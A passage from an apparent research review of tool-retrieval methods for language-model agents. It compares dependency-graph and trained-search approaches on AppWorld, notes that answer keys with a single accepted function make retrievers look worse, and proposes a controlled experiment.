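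These recommendations combine results from separate experiments, because nobody seems to have compared a tested dependency graph with a trained search model on the same requests. Li and colleagues left out methods that need training, and neither Zhou and colleagues nor *ToolSearcher* included a dependency walk. Li and colleagues and *ToolSearcher* both used AppWorld, but Li and colleagues' method returned 15 functions, while *ToolSearcher* could retrieve up to 40 over eight searches. A fair comparison would need the same limit on the number of functions retrieved and an answer key that accepts equivalent functions. *Tool Retrievers Are Underestimated* (2026) argues that keys with only one accepted answer make retrievers look worse than they are.

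The most useful missing experiment would give a small model three tool lists of equal length, one from embeddings, one from tested dependencies and one from a trained searcher, and measure how many tasks it completes with each. Giving a current large model the same tasks, the full list and enough tokens to reason would show whether it needs any of the three shorter lists.
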